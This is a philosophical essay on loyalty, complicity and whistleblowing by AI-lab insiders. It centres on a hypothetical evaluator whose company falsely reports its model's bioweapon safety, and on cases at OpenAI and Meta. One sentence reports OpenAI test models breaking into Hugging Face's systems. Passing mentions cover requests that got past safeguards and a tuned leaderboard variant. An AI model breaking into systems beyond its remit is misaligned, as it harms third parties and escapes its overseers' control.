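A more serious difficulty is that companies write their own mission statements and can rewrite them. If rational loyalty is owed to the current text, a company could remove the basis for its employees' objections by deleting a sentence. Loyalty to the text in force when they joined starts to look like a way of holding the company to its earlier promises. Many frontier AI companies also say they exist to benefit humanity, and an insider can use such a mission to justify silence. If she believes her company is more careful than its rivals, she may think a scandal would harm the mission by helping them.

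### Colleagues

Duska's argument is about companies, so it leaves room for loyalty to the people who work in them. The evaluator's colleagues may have covered for her when she was ill, or told her about doubts they hid from their managers. If she leaks the results, some could come under suspicion, and all could lose money if the company's value falls. *Conflicting Loyalties* (2025), a study of potential whistleblowers, notes that they may feel torn between two loyalties, one of them to a colleague whom their disclosure would harm.

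Loyalty to colleagues matters most in how the evaluator speaks. She can leave out the names of junior staff and say that the tests were her own, so that nobody else takes the blame. But it would be odd for colleagues who knowingly approved the false report to demand her silence as friends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who attends to his dying mother is not disloyal to a friend who was counting on him, though he may owe the friend an apology. Similarly, if the evaluator puts the public first and an innocent colleague suffers for it, she could owe that colleague an apology without having been disloyal. Some colleagues may also want her to speak, particularly the other testers, whose honest work the report misrepresents.

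### Duties that come with a role

Jobs can create duties even for people who feel no loyalty. A judge, for example, has to apply the law even when she would prefer another result. Delmas wrote that, on most accounts of professional ethics, the demands of an office are genuine moral demands as long as the institution has some value. Many jobs require confidentiality, so the evaluator might have a duty of secrecy just because she is an evaluator.

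The strongest version of this view uses an idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. An ordinary reason for secrecy is weighed against the reasons for disclosure, and the weightier side prevails. An exclusionary reason is a reason to disregard certain considerations altogether. Raz's main example was the duty to obey the law, since a legal rule is supposed to replace each person's own assessment of what it requires. If the evaluator's duty of secrecy is exclusionary too, she would be wrong even to ask whether the danger to the public outweighs it.

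The reason for such a rule, as for a broad confidentiality agreement, is that a company cannot rely on each employee's judgement about which secrets matter. Some philosophers add that people who disregard their roles undermine confidence in valuable institutions such as the courts. But a rule can exclude some considerations without excluding others. The evaluator's rule might reasonably exclude her opinion that the company's strategy is foolish, or her annoyance at a missed promotion. It is much harder to justify excluding her knowledge that officials are relying on a false claim about biological weapons.

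The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee has a more general reply, which Delmas summarises. Under her "gap thesis", the formal rules of a position can never fully match the moral responsibilities that justify the position, because institutions write rules in general terms and cannot foresee every situation. Under her "moral roles thesis", when the two conflict, people ought to follow the moral responsibilities, other things being equal. The moral purpose of safety testing is presumably to reveal dangers in time for people to act on them. A secrecy rule serves that purpose when it keeps weapon instructions from criminals, but defeats it when it keeps officials from learning that the danger exists.

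The company could dispute this account of the role by saying that it hired the evaluator to inform its managers, who then decide what to do, and not as a public inspector. Delmas conceded that she had given no reasons to accept Brownlee's two theses, and relied instead on the historical dangers of following formal roles without question. So an evaluator who appeals to the purpose of her role needs evidence of that purpose, such as the company's statements about why it tests models. The false report is itself fairly good evidence, since the company used her tests to reassure outsiders.

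Bocchiola and Ceva (2021), in *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, argue that whistleblowing is part of an officeholder's role, in keeping with the "Deontic" theories. This view fits a government department more easily than a private company, but an AI company takes on a somewhat public role when officials depend on its safety reports.

### What a lab's secrecy protects

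The deference a secrecy rule deserves depends on what it protects. AI labs have at least five good reasons for secrecy, and these reasons differ in how much they benefit people outside the labs.

| Reason for secrecy | Benefit to the company | Does it also protect the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Thieves cannot use a model that was expensive to build | Yes, because thieves could also strip out safeguards against misuse |
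| Information that would help attackers, such as a way round a safeguard | Fewer attacks on its products | Yes, especially until the company fixes the weakness |
| Colleagues' privacy | Staff can trust their employer | It protects the staff, but few other people |
| Candid internal debate | Staff can admit mistakes and raise doubts | Indirectly, if candour leads to safer decisions |
| Trade secrets | Rivals cannot copy its methods | Mostly no, although some methods could help a reckless developer |

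An insider almost never needs to reveal model weights to warn anyone. The evaluator's test logs are a more practical problem, because they may contain the requests that got past the safeguards and the weapon instructions the model gave, both of which could help attackers. If a newspaper printed them, it could cause the harm she fears. She could tell officials that the model gave usable help in several tests, and show the logs only to people who can handle them safely.

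The need for candid debate is easier to abuse as a reason for confidentiality. A rule against repeating what people say in meetings protects an engineer who voices a half-formed worry, but it gives the same protection to managers who discuss how to leave the worst results out of a report.

Trade secrets mainly matter to competitors. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, sued OpenAI for allegedly stealing its secrets. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). Fairness gives employees a reason to respect trade secrets even if the public gains little, but the chance that a rival might benefit is a weak reason to keep people in danger.

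Delmas found a related problem with government secrecy. She accepted that states may hide some things, such as military operations, but argued that they claim to need secrecy for national security much more often than they actually need it. US officials said that the release of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, endangered troops, but no evidence supported this claim. AI companies may be similarly tempted to exaggerate, although the record of governments can't show how often companies do so. Delmas also argued that a loss of trust isn't regrettable when an institution doesn't deserve it. If the evaluator's company objected that a disclosure would weaken confidence in its safety reports, the evaluator could answer that one of those reports is false.

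### OpenAI's charter and its former staff

OpenAI is a real test of loyalty to a mission, because its former staff used its founding principles against it. The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its later charter contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and commits the company to stop competing with any careful project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and to start helping it. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled, and announced that all investors and employees signed agreements putting the charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

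In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to transfer control of its business from the nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and do charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees asked a federal court for permission to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). They argued that giving up the nonprofit's controlling role would "fundamentally violate its mission" (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*). They also presented the change as a betrayal of the staff. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that the nonprofit structure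 had been a critical condition of their involvement. The judge rejected the brief because it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions before her, according to the order quoted in *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*.

Later that month, more than 30 people and organisations published Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee OpenAI's nonprofit. The signatories asked them to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control, relying largely on the charter, corporate filings and Altman's public statements. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted nine former employees among the signatories. The list also includes Page Hedley, who was at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, which makes ten. Five of the ten had also joined the court brief.

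The letter is a good example of rational loyalty. It defended principles that OpenAI had published, and its signatories went to officials with legal authority over the charity. They also wanted to preserve the organisation's existing structure. This fits what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a loyal opposition, whose criticism is compatible with the good of what it criticises. OpenAI had also asked its employees to put the charter above their own money, so it has little basis for calling them disloyal when they take the charter seriously.

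The brief is harder to call loyal, since it supported a lawsuit by the owner of a rival company. One of its signatories, Todor Markov, added a declaration that Altman was "a person of low integrity" and that the charter had been a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic staff. If Markov was right, OpenAI's leaders never meant the values that its employees were loyal to, so the employees had little basis for rational loyalty to the company. His declaration reads more like a judgement that the company had forfeited his loyalty than an attempt to help it recover. By then he was working for a competitor, Anthropic, but he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won.

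OpenAI answered that it was keeping its mission. "Our nonprofit isn't going anywhere," it told Goldman, and it said that its for-profit arm would have the same structure as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work", and xAI. It had also argued in court that its unusual structure made it harder to attract investors and skilled staff. On this view, a loyal employee would want OpenAI to have the money to build AGI well. The charter gives this view some support, since in it OpenAI anticipates needing "substantial resources". The letter argued that OpenAI's purpose is for AGI to benefit humanity, whoever builds it, so a competitive advantage is not enough to justify the change. The comparison with Anthropic and xAI is unlikely to satisfy people who joined OpenAI because a nonprofit controlled it.

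OpenAI also questioned its critics' motives. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, a journalist's account of a letter that OpenAI's lawyers sent in May 2025, quotes their claim that many of the company's most powerful detractors "stand to massively profit if OpenAI falters". The organisers of Not For Private Gain responded that none of their signatories worked for a competitor and that no competitor had funded them. So the remark about Anthropic applies to Markov, but not to the signatories of Not For Private Gain.

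Motives are just as hard to read among people who side with management. OpenAI's lawyers denied that staff backed Altman in 2023 for financial reasons. A former employee who signed the petition for his return called this a lie, because employees were about to sell shares and had millions of dollars at stake. But the same person said many signed because they thought the company would otherwise die, which is closer to loyalty, though many of them did not really trust Altman.

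Even sincere loyalty would not show that the former staff were right. Delmas makes this point about Edward Snowden, whom President Obama refused to call a patriot. The philosopher Stephen Nathanson thought Snowden might well be one, since he seemed to act out of concern for his country, but added that patriots have often harmed their countries. Likewise, former employees could be devoted to OpenAI's mission and still be mistaken about which corporate structure would serve it.

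On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025) attributes this change to pressure from the two attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general had begun her review months before the letter, so it is unclear how much the former staff contributed. The restructuring went ahead that October, on terms that Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called a "substantial improvement", though still contrary to the mission. The new company had to adopt the charter, and its directors must consider only the mission in decisions on safety and security. The nonprofit can dismiss directors who neglect the mission, but the two boards had the same members except for one person, so the directors would largely be judging themselves.

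## When silence makes an insider complicit in misleading the public

The former staff who opposed OpenAI's restructuring objected to a plan the company had announced. By contrast, the evaluator's company is hiding something, and its false report describes tests she ran. She has not lied, and staying quiet would not break a promise. But if her silence helps the company deceive people, the outlook that forbids her to lie may also require her to speak up.

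### From complicity to disclosure

Complicity is responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits, because one contributes to it. An argument from complicity to disclosure could run as follows:

1. The company is seriously deceiving people who rely on what it says.
2. It is pro tanto wrong to contribute knowingly to a serious deception, even one that others would carry on alone.
3. The evaluator contributes to the deception for as long as she keeps quiet.
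4. Nothing short of disclosure would end her contribution.
5. So she has a pro tanto duty to disclose what she knows.

None of the premises depends on how much harm the disclosure would prevent. Jing explains in *Speaking Truth to Power* that, on complicity-based views, complicity is a moral wrong whatever the wrongdoing leads to. The evaluator could accept the argument even if she thought nobody would ever use the model to make a weapon.

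Deception requires more than a mistake. The evaluator's managers had her results, but they may have honestly judged that the model's answers were too garbled to count as "usable help". She should find out how they classified those answers before she accuses anyone. If the managers knew the instructions would work, the report is a deception, and a serious one because officials rely on it.

The premise about contributing to a deception is harder for a consequentialist to accept, since the report would mislead just as many people without her. But the philosopher Christopher Kutz argued, in a view that *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* summarises, that people who intentionally participate in a wrong are accountable for it regardless of the difference they make. Suppose a man belonged to a group that killed 35,000 civilians for no military purpose, and says he doesn't care because the same number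 would have died without him. There is something morally wrong with him, even if he is right about the number.

Kutz's principle may not cover the evaluator, who intended to test a model and never meant to deceive anyone. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, extended it to people who participate knowingly, and held that they are blameworthy whether or not they contribute causally. The extended principle would apply to her from the day she learned what was in the report, if keeping quiet counts as participating.

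### Davis's complicity theory

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosopher Michael Davis. He noticed that whistleblowers are usually "deeply involved in the activity they reveal" (quoted in Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing: Should you ever break with protocol?*), and suggested that their duty comes from this involvement, not from their ability to prevent harm. He was opposing the harm-based view, associated with Richard De George, that insiders must disclose when doing so would probably prevent serious public harm at a reasonable risk to themselves.

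Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, offered his theory as a better fit with what people know about real whistleblowers. It has six conditions, which Kenyon, in *Repercussions and responsibility*, also paraphrases. An insider must reveal what she knows if:

- she knows it because of her work for the organisation;
- she is a voluntary member of the organisation;
- she believes that the organisation is doing something seriously wrong;
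- she believes that her work will contribute to the wrong unless she reveals what she knows;
- she is justified in holding these two beliefs;
- the two beliefs are true.

Unlike an outsider who found the logs on a train, the evaluator easily meets the condition about how she got her information, because she ran the tests. She is also a voluntary member of the company, although an employee who would have to leave the country if she lost her job is less free to quit.

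The justified-belief condition rules out acting on rumour. A colleague who heard about the results over lunch would need better evidence before acting. The truth condition is odd as a guide to action, because an insider can only check whether her belief is true by checking her evidence. It means that a careful insider who turns out to be wrong never had a duty to disclose, although nobody should blame her for thinking she did.

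Davis did not require the insider to exhaust internal channels, but his condition about contribution has partly the same effect. If a conversation with a director would get the report corrected, the evaluator can keep her work from contributing to the deception without going public. Davis's 1996 version of the condition requires only that her work will contribute to the wrong if she stays silent. Kenyon's paraphrase adds that the problem will probably continue if she doesn't report it. This addition would excuse an insider who expected the problem to end without her, for example because the company was about to withdraw the report, but not one who was sure that nobody would listen, since she would expect the problem to continue.

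### Three paradoxes and Kline's reply

Davis's test case was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. The night before the launch in January 1986, Boisjoly argued that cold weather could make the rockets' rubber seals fail. His managers overruled him, and all seven crew members died. He later testified before the presidential commission that investigated the disaster. Davis thought the harm-based view faced three paradoxes, meaning real conflicts between the theory and the facts.

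Whistleblowers usually suffer a great deal for speaking out. If people have a duty to disclose only when the personal risk is reasonable, then many whistleblowers who seem to have done their duty had no such duty. This is the paradox of burden. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that fear of retaliation had weighed against speaking in at least 13 of its 30 cases, and social consequences in at least 14. All 30 people spoke anyway, so we can't tell from these figures how many others stayed silent.

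The paradox of missing harm is that some whistleblowers reveal a wrong when there is no injury left to prevent. Boisjoly's testimony, for example, could not save the Challenger crew. Likewise, the evaluator might discover the false report after the company had withdrawn the model and nobody could misuse it any more.

Whistleblowers also often fail to prevent the harm that worries them. This is the paradox of failure. Many expect to fail. The evidence on this point was clear for only 17 people in the 30 case studies, and 12 of those 17 had doubted that anyone would act on their disclosures. It would be hard to argue that those 12 were justified in expecting to succeed. Yet by the study's assessment, at least 87% of the whistleblowers acted partly from moral motives.

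If the duty comes from complicity, these facts are less puzzling. It is wrong to keep helping with a fraud, even for someone who would lose their job by stopping. A cover-up is wrong even after the accident is over, and an insider can stop contributing to it even if nobody listens to their warning.

In *On complicity theory*, Kline (2006) answered that the paradoxes rest on misunderstandings of the older view, or on misreadings of cases like Challenger. This reply has some merit. An accurate account of why Challenger failed could help prevent the next accident, so Boisjoly's testimony could still prevent harm. A person can also have good reason to expect disclosure to prevent harm, even if it turns out not to. A defender of the harm-based view can also say that very costly whistleblowing is admirable but not required. This last answer is the least convincing for people involved in the wrong.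 An engineer who had helped prepare a false account of the accident could not justify staying silent on the grounds that honesty would end his career.

Kline's main objection is that Davis cannot explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers when disclosures can damage a company's reputation and lose workers their jobs and shareholders their money. If the purpose of disclosure were to keep the evaluator's conscience clear, other people would have little reason to accept that harm.

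The best reply is that the reason for a duty can differ from the reason for protecting those who carry it out. A trial witness has a duty not to lie because lying would wrong the court and the parties, but the law protects witnesses because trials need accurate evidence. Similarly, the evaluator could have a duty to stop helping deceive officials, and the public could protect her because it wants to know about dangerous models. She also owes that duty to the people the report deceives, so they have a stake in whether she fulfils it.

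The reply leaves a gap in Davis's theory. Suppose an accountant at the same company finds the test logs by accident. None of her work has gone into the report, so she has no duty to disclose under Davis's theory, even though the public is in the same danger. If she does have a duty, it must come from that danger.

In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, Ceva and Bocchiola (2018) consider whistleblowing praiseworthy but not obligatory when it is understood as an act of individual dissent. But a complicit insider has a different reason to speak, because she would be ending her own part in a wrong. In *Obligatory whistleblowing*, Boot (2019) argued that complicity can give civil servants a duty to disclose. He also held, in *Classified public whistleblowing*, that leaking classified information is pro tanto wrong because it breaks promises, violates the duties of a role and disrespects the democratic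 allocation of power. The last reason does not apply to the evaluator's company, because no voters gave it the authority to keep its test results secret.

### Whether silence contributes to a deception

The weakest premise is that the evaluator contributes just by keeping quiet. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary contribution "of a causal (or potentially causal) sort" to someone else's wrong. They think deliberately overlooking a wrong sometimes falls short of complicity, because the overlooking has no effect on the wrong.

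Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, likewise argued that accomplices always make a causal difference through the person who commits the main wrong. He thought that merely failing to prevent someone else's wrong often does not make a person an accomplice, because people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs, and stepping in is typically more burdensome and less effective than refusing to help. These reasons are weaker in the evaluator's case, since she is one of the few people who know that the report is false, and one sentence from her to the right official could expose it.

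One way an evaluator's silence could have a causal effect is through her managers' expectations. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a witness's tolerance becomes complicity if criminals know the witness won't report them and so commit another crime. A manager who knows that every tester has signed a confidentiality agreement has less to fear from publishing a false report. If that assurance affected the decision to publish, the testers' dependable silence helped make the deception possible, even though none of them intended it. But the evaluator may not be able to tell whether her managers thought about this.

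Silence also affects the report's readers. If they see that the company tested its model and that none of the testers has objected, they have some reason to trust the result. This applies mainly to testers whom outsiders know about, because people who have never heard of the evaluator can't infer anything from her silence.

In *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence*, Donohue thinks that causal accounts miss clear cases of complicity. For example, Benedict sits on the board of a corporation that he knows is doing something seriously wrong, and he says nothing to the other directors, regulators or the press. He seems complicit even if speaking would have changed nothing and he never meant to help the corporation do wrong. Donohue explains this by arguing that people have duties concerning what others believe and decide, and that someone who fails in such a duty is complicit in the wrong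 it concerned. One such duty is to take reasonable care not to create or confirm false beliefs in others, whether by acting or by failing to act.

Donohue's account describes Benedict well, but it cannot establish that the evaluator has a duty to disclose. If the evaluator is complicit because she failed in a duty to speak, her complicity can't also be the reason she has that duty. Someone has to show first that she ought to speak, perhaps because her role requires it. Complicity then explains why she shares responsibility for the deception if she doesn't.

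The evaluator's work is a better basis for the premise. She ran tests, and the company is using their existence to make a false claim believable. She ran them innocently. Suppose a man lends his neighbour a ladder and then learns that the neighbour uses it every night for burglaries. He did nothing wrong by lending it, but he can't leave it there for another month and say he is only failing to prevent a crime. The evaluator can't take her tests back, but she can tell the report's readers what they found.

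### How much involvement is enough

Insiders can be involved in the same false report in very different ways.

| What the insider did | How it helps the deception | What her silence does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the false sentence | She is one of the deceivers | Leaves her own lie uncorrected |
| Ran tests that the report describes | Real tests make the false claim credible | Leaves her work in use as false evidence |
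| Put her name to the report or presented it | Readers trust it partly because of her | Lets readers assume that she still endorses it |
| Learned that the report is false | It doesn't, unless managers counted on her silence | Usually leaves things as they were |

An insider who writes a false public statement is more than complicit. Lepora and Goodin call people who carry out a wrong together co-principals and hold each fully responsible for it. The insider must correct the statement because she wrote it, and this duty does not depend on a theory of complicity.

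To compare the contributions of people who are less involved, Lepora and Goodin ask, among other things, how essential each contribution was, how close it came to the wrong itself and whether it can be reversed. The evaluator's tests might not have been essential, since the report could have cited other people's instead. A respected scientist's endorsement could matter more if, without it, a government agency would have demanded its own tests. Both can still largely undo what they did, because a false claim becomes much less persuasive once readers know that its supposed supporters reject it.

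The summary of their book gives their account of blame as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether someone acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing to something and knew it was wrong. Shared purpose is the extent to which she wanted what the wrongdoers wanted. Suppose that each factor runs from 0 to 1 and that the deception's badness is 0.8. When the evaluator ran her tests, she did not know how the company would use them, so her responsibility and blame were both 0. Once she knows and freely leaves the false report uncorrected, her responsibility rises to 1. If her contribution is 0.3 and she has no shared purpose, her blame is responsibility times badness times contribution, or 1 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. For a scientist who knowingly goes on endorsing the report, with a contribution of 0.7, blame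 is 0.56. If a threat from the company halves the scientist's responsibility, that blame falls to 0.28.

These numbers are invented, and no one could measure the real ones, but the formula is useful for its structure. The evaluator cannot clear herself by saying she never wanted to deceive anyone, because the first half of the formula does not depend on what she wanted. The accountant who found the logs contributed nothing and shared no one's purpose, so her score is 0.

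An insider's rank also matters. Santoro (2023), in *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption*, pointed out that people in a hierarchy have unequal power to resist unjust practices, and argued that people who contribute in different roles bear different degrees of responsibility. The head of testing, for instance, could have refused to approve the report. If she says nothing, her staff may also conclude that the matter is closed, so her silence has more effect than theirs. A junior tester who told the head of testing in writing that the report was false has already used most of the power she had inside the company.

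Kenyon added that theories of whistleblowing, including Davis's, leave out how unequally retaliation affects people. She proposed that the duty to speak should grow with a person's privilege, because a privileged employee is likely to suffer less for it. In an AI company, a senior researcher with millions of dollars in shares and offers from three competitors risks less by speaking than a contractor on a temporary visa. Her proposal is a sensible way to decide who should speak first when several people know the same thing, but it does not permit the contractor to put her name on a report she knows is false.

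Silence therefore becomes wrongful when an insider knows that the deception is still using something she provided, such as her results or her reputation. Knowing about the deception is not enough. The evaluator meets this condition, though only barely if hers was one of many sets of tests. Some other cases will be hard to judge. An engineer who built the software that runs the tests has contributed to the report in a sense, but so has the office electrician. It seems reasonable to ask whether readers would trust the false claim less if they knew the truth about that person's contribution. They would if they knew what the evaluator's tests had found, but learning about the electrician's work would make no difference.

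### Resigning

The evaluator's contribution might end without any disclosure outside the company. If she objects and the company corrects the report, she has no reason to tell anyone else, and Santoro held that disclosure should be a last resort in any case. If the board hears her objection but leaves the report unchanged, she might think of resigning.

Resigning means she will run no more tests for the company to misreport, but the published report still describes the tests she ran last spring. Read literally, Davis's condition of voluntary membership would release her from the duty on the day she left. That would be strange, because anyone could then escape the duty by giving notice. It makes more sense to ask whether she was a voluntary member when she did the work the company is now using.

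Having written some of the code that trains the model would not make the evaluator complicit in misleading the public, even if the code stayed in the product for years, because training code is not a statement to the public. It could make her complicit in some other wrong, such as selling a dangerous product, but disclosing the test results would not remove her code from that product. Insiders who feel responsible for everything their former employer does may be confusing these two kinds of complicity.

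How the evaluator resigns can also matter. Many people who leave technology companies post a warm farewell message. If she wrote that she was proud of the company's careful approach to safety, she would give readers a new reason to believe the report. Donohue's duty of reasonable care seems right here, since such a message confirms a false belief people already hold. She could at least avoid confirming it by leaving without comment.

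Donohue (2021), in *A Deliberative Conception of Moral Complicity*, held that a complicit person bears some responsibility for the wrong, though less than the person who commits it, and may owe the victims an apology or reparation. The report's readers need the truth about the evaluator's tests, and her resignation wouldn't give it to them. So if the company has refused to correct the report, the premise that only disclosure would end her contribution still holds. The disclosure can be limited. She could tell the officials who rely on the report that its claim about biological weapons is false, and offer to show them the evidence, without giving anything to the press.

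### Staying to make things safer

Some insiders think they can do more good by staying. The evaluator might be the most careful tester at the company, and if she left, her replacement could miss the next dangerous result. She might also hope to be head of testing in two years.

Lepora and Goodin take this kind of reasoning seriously. They were thinking of humanitarian organisations that help supply a warlord because people will otherwise starve. Such organisations may be right to do this, but Lepora and Goodin would still say they are contributing to a wrong, and think it more honest to admit this than to deny it because their intentions are pure. An evaluator who stays for the sake of safety would be in a similar position. She might be justified, but the officials misled in the meantime would still have a complaint against her.

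Her justification for staying depends on what she can change. Santoro's point about rank applies again, because a head of testing can insist on reviewing the next report before publication, while a junior tester may only be able to hope for a better one. It also matters whether the company would use her presence to reassure people. If it tells officials that its respected safety team is still at work, she makes the deception more effective by staying.

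She could repeat the argument for staying every year, because there will always be another release to make safer, and so put off speaking until she retires. She can guard against this by deciding now what would change her mind. For example, she could resolve to go to the regulator if the company has not corrected the report before it releases its next model. If that deadline passes and she finds a reason to extend it, she should suspect that she is protecting her job.

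An insider can speak out without leaving the lab. The evaluator could report the false claim to an official and come to work the next day, although she might be unwelcome there. Her chance to improve safety is a reason to stay silent only if she would lose that chance by speaking.

### OpenAI's computing pledge

Real disputes about the candour of AI companies are messier than the evaluator's case. Some concern statements that were false when the company made them, some concern pledges that the company may have meant sincerely but failed to keep, and others concern true statements that mislead people.

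In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to this problem over four years. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

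OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. That August, he wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This differs from the original promise, which was about a specific research problem, because "safety efforts" could include ordinary work on current products. OpenAI can fairly say that the four years had not run out. But if the team's computing power was as limited as the reports suggest, outsiders who relied on the announcement had a false picture of what the company was doing.

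The company may have made the pledge sincerely in July 2023, even though it later broke it. The deception would begin when people there knew that the computing power wasn't coming and let the public go on believing that it was. Leike had co-written the announcement, and his reputation was a reason to believe it, so he had a stronger reason to speak than an engineer elsewhere in the company who knew about the refused requests. He corrected the impression without giving figures or describing methods. Insiders who have lent their names to a pledge can often do the same, because the public only needs to know that the company isn't keeping it.

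### What OpenAI's board did not know

Helen Toner was one of the directors who voted to remove Altman in November 2023. The board said at the time that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave almost no details. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had given them inaccurate information, on multiple occasions, about the company's few formal safety processes.

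Bret Taylor, who had become chair of the board, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. He pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that the old board's decision was not based on concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's statements to investors and customers. That finding is about why the directors acted, so it doesn't settle whether what Altman told them about safety processes was accurate. On that question, the public has mainly Toner's account.

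Her claims combine alleged false statements with alleged omissions. The charge about safety processes is closest to the evaluator's case, but the people allegedly deceived were the company's own directors. The public had an indirect stake, because OpenAI had told people that its nonprofit board would hold it to its mission, and a board with bad information could not do that. If an employee had prepared an accurate list of the safety processes and then learned that the directors had received a misleading version, she could have ended her part in the deception by sending them the original. When the people being deceived are inside the company, the premise that only outside disclosure can correct the deception is usually false, and an employee's promise of secrecy gives her no reason to withhold the truth from them.

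### Meta's leaderboard score

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a high score for one of them, Maverick, on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare the answers of different models. Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was tuned for conversation and differed from the version developers could download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. The released version ranked far lower when LMArena tested it.

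Meta said it experiments with many custom variants of its models. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its generative AI work, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained the models on test questions. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests.

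This looks like selective emphasis. The words "experimental chat version" were true, and a very attentive reader might have asked what they meant, but most readers would have assumed they could download the model with the high score. Someone who ran the leaderboard test for Meta contributed to that impression much as the evaluator contributed to her company's report.

Even so, she would have had a weaker case for breaking a promise of secrecy. Davis's duty arises only when the wrong is serious, and an inflated ranking mostly wastes customers' time and money. Outsiders could also discover the problem by testing the released model, and they did so within days. Outsiders would find it harder to repeat the evaluator's tests, because they might not know how she got the model to give dangerous answers, and few of them could safely check whether the answers would work.

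## When danger to the public creates a duty to warn

If the accountant who found the test logs by accident has a duty to speak, that duty comes from the danger to the public. A company can create such a danger without deceiving anyone. If the evaluator's company had released its model without publishing a safety report, it would not have lied, but the model would be just as useful to someone building a weapon.

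A company can endanger people with a model it has not released. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote in Fortune (2026) that a focus on release dates ignores the advanced systems AI companies use internally, which can pose serious risks "even for third parties". Outsiders may not know that such a system exists, so its developer can leave them unaware of the danger without saying anything false.

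### From rescue to warning

Most people accept a duty of rescue. In the philosopher Peter Singer's example, a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even though it will ruin his clothes. The duty doesn't depend on Singer's consequentialism. Scanlon, a non-consequentialist, also held that it is wrong to let something very bad happen when one could prevent it at a slight or even moderate sacrifice.

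Warning people is often the easiest way to rescue them. A hiker who knows that the bridge ahead is rotten only has to tell the people walking towards it, not repair it. If she keeps quiet and it collapses under them, not having built it is a poor defence. An insider may be in a similar position, since neither the people at risk nor the officials who could protect them can act on a danger they don't know about.

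But the insider's case is rarely as clear as that of the child in the pond. The child will certainly drown without help, and the passer-by can easily reach him and would lose only a set of clothes. An insider at an AI company may think a disaster unlikely, doubt that anyone will listen, and expect to lose her job. Twenty colleagues may know what she knows, which tempts each of them to leave the warning to someone else. Unlike the passer-by, she has also promised confidentiality.

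### The Tarasoff ruling

The best-known legal ruling on danger and confidentiality is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). According to the complaint, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, in August 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. Poddar did not name her, but she was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help have Poddar committed. Officers detained him, thought him rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then ordered no further action to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in October Poddar killed her.

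Traditionally, the common law imposed no general duty to warn people about what others might do to them. It made an exception for anyone with a special relationship to the dangerous person or to the potential victim. The court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient is enough, even if the therapist doesn't know the victim. A therapist who determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence, or who should have determined it by the standards of the profession, must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The police had no special relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff, so they had no legal duty to warn her, although Moore had told them of the danger.

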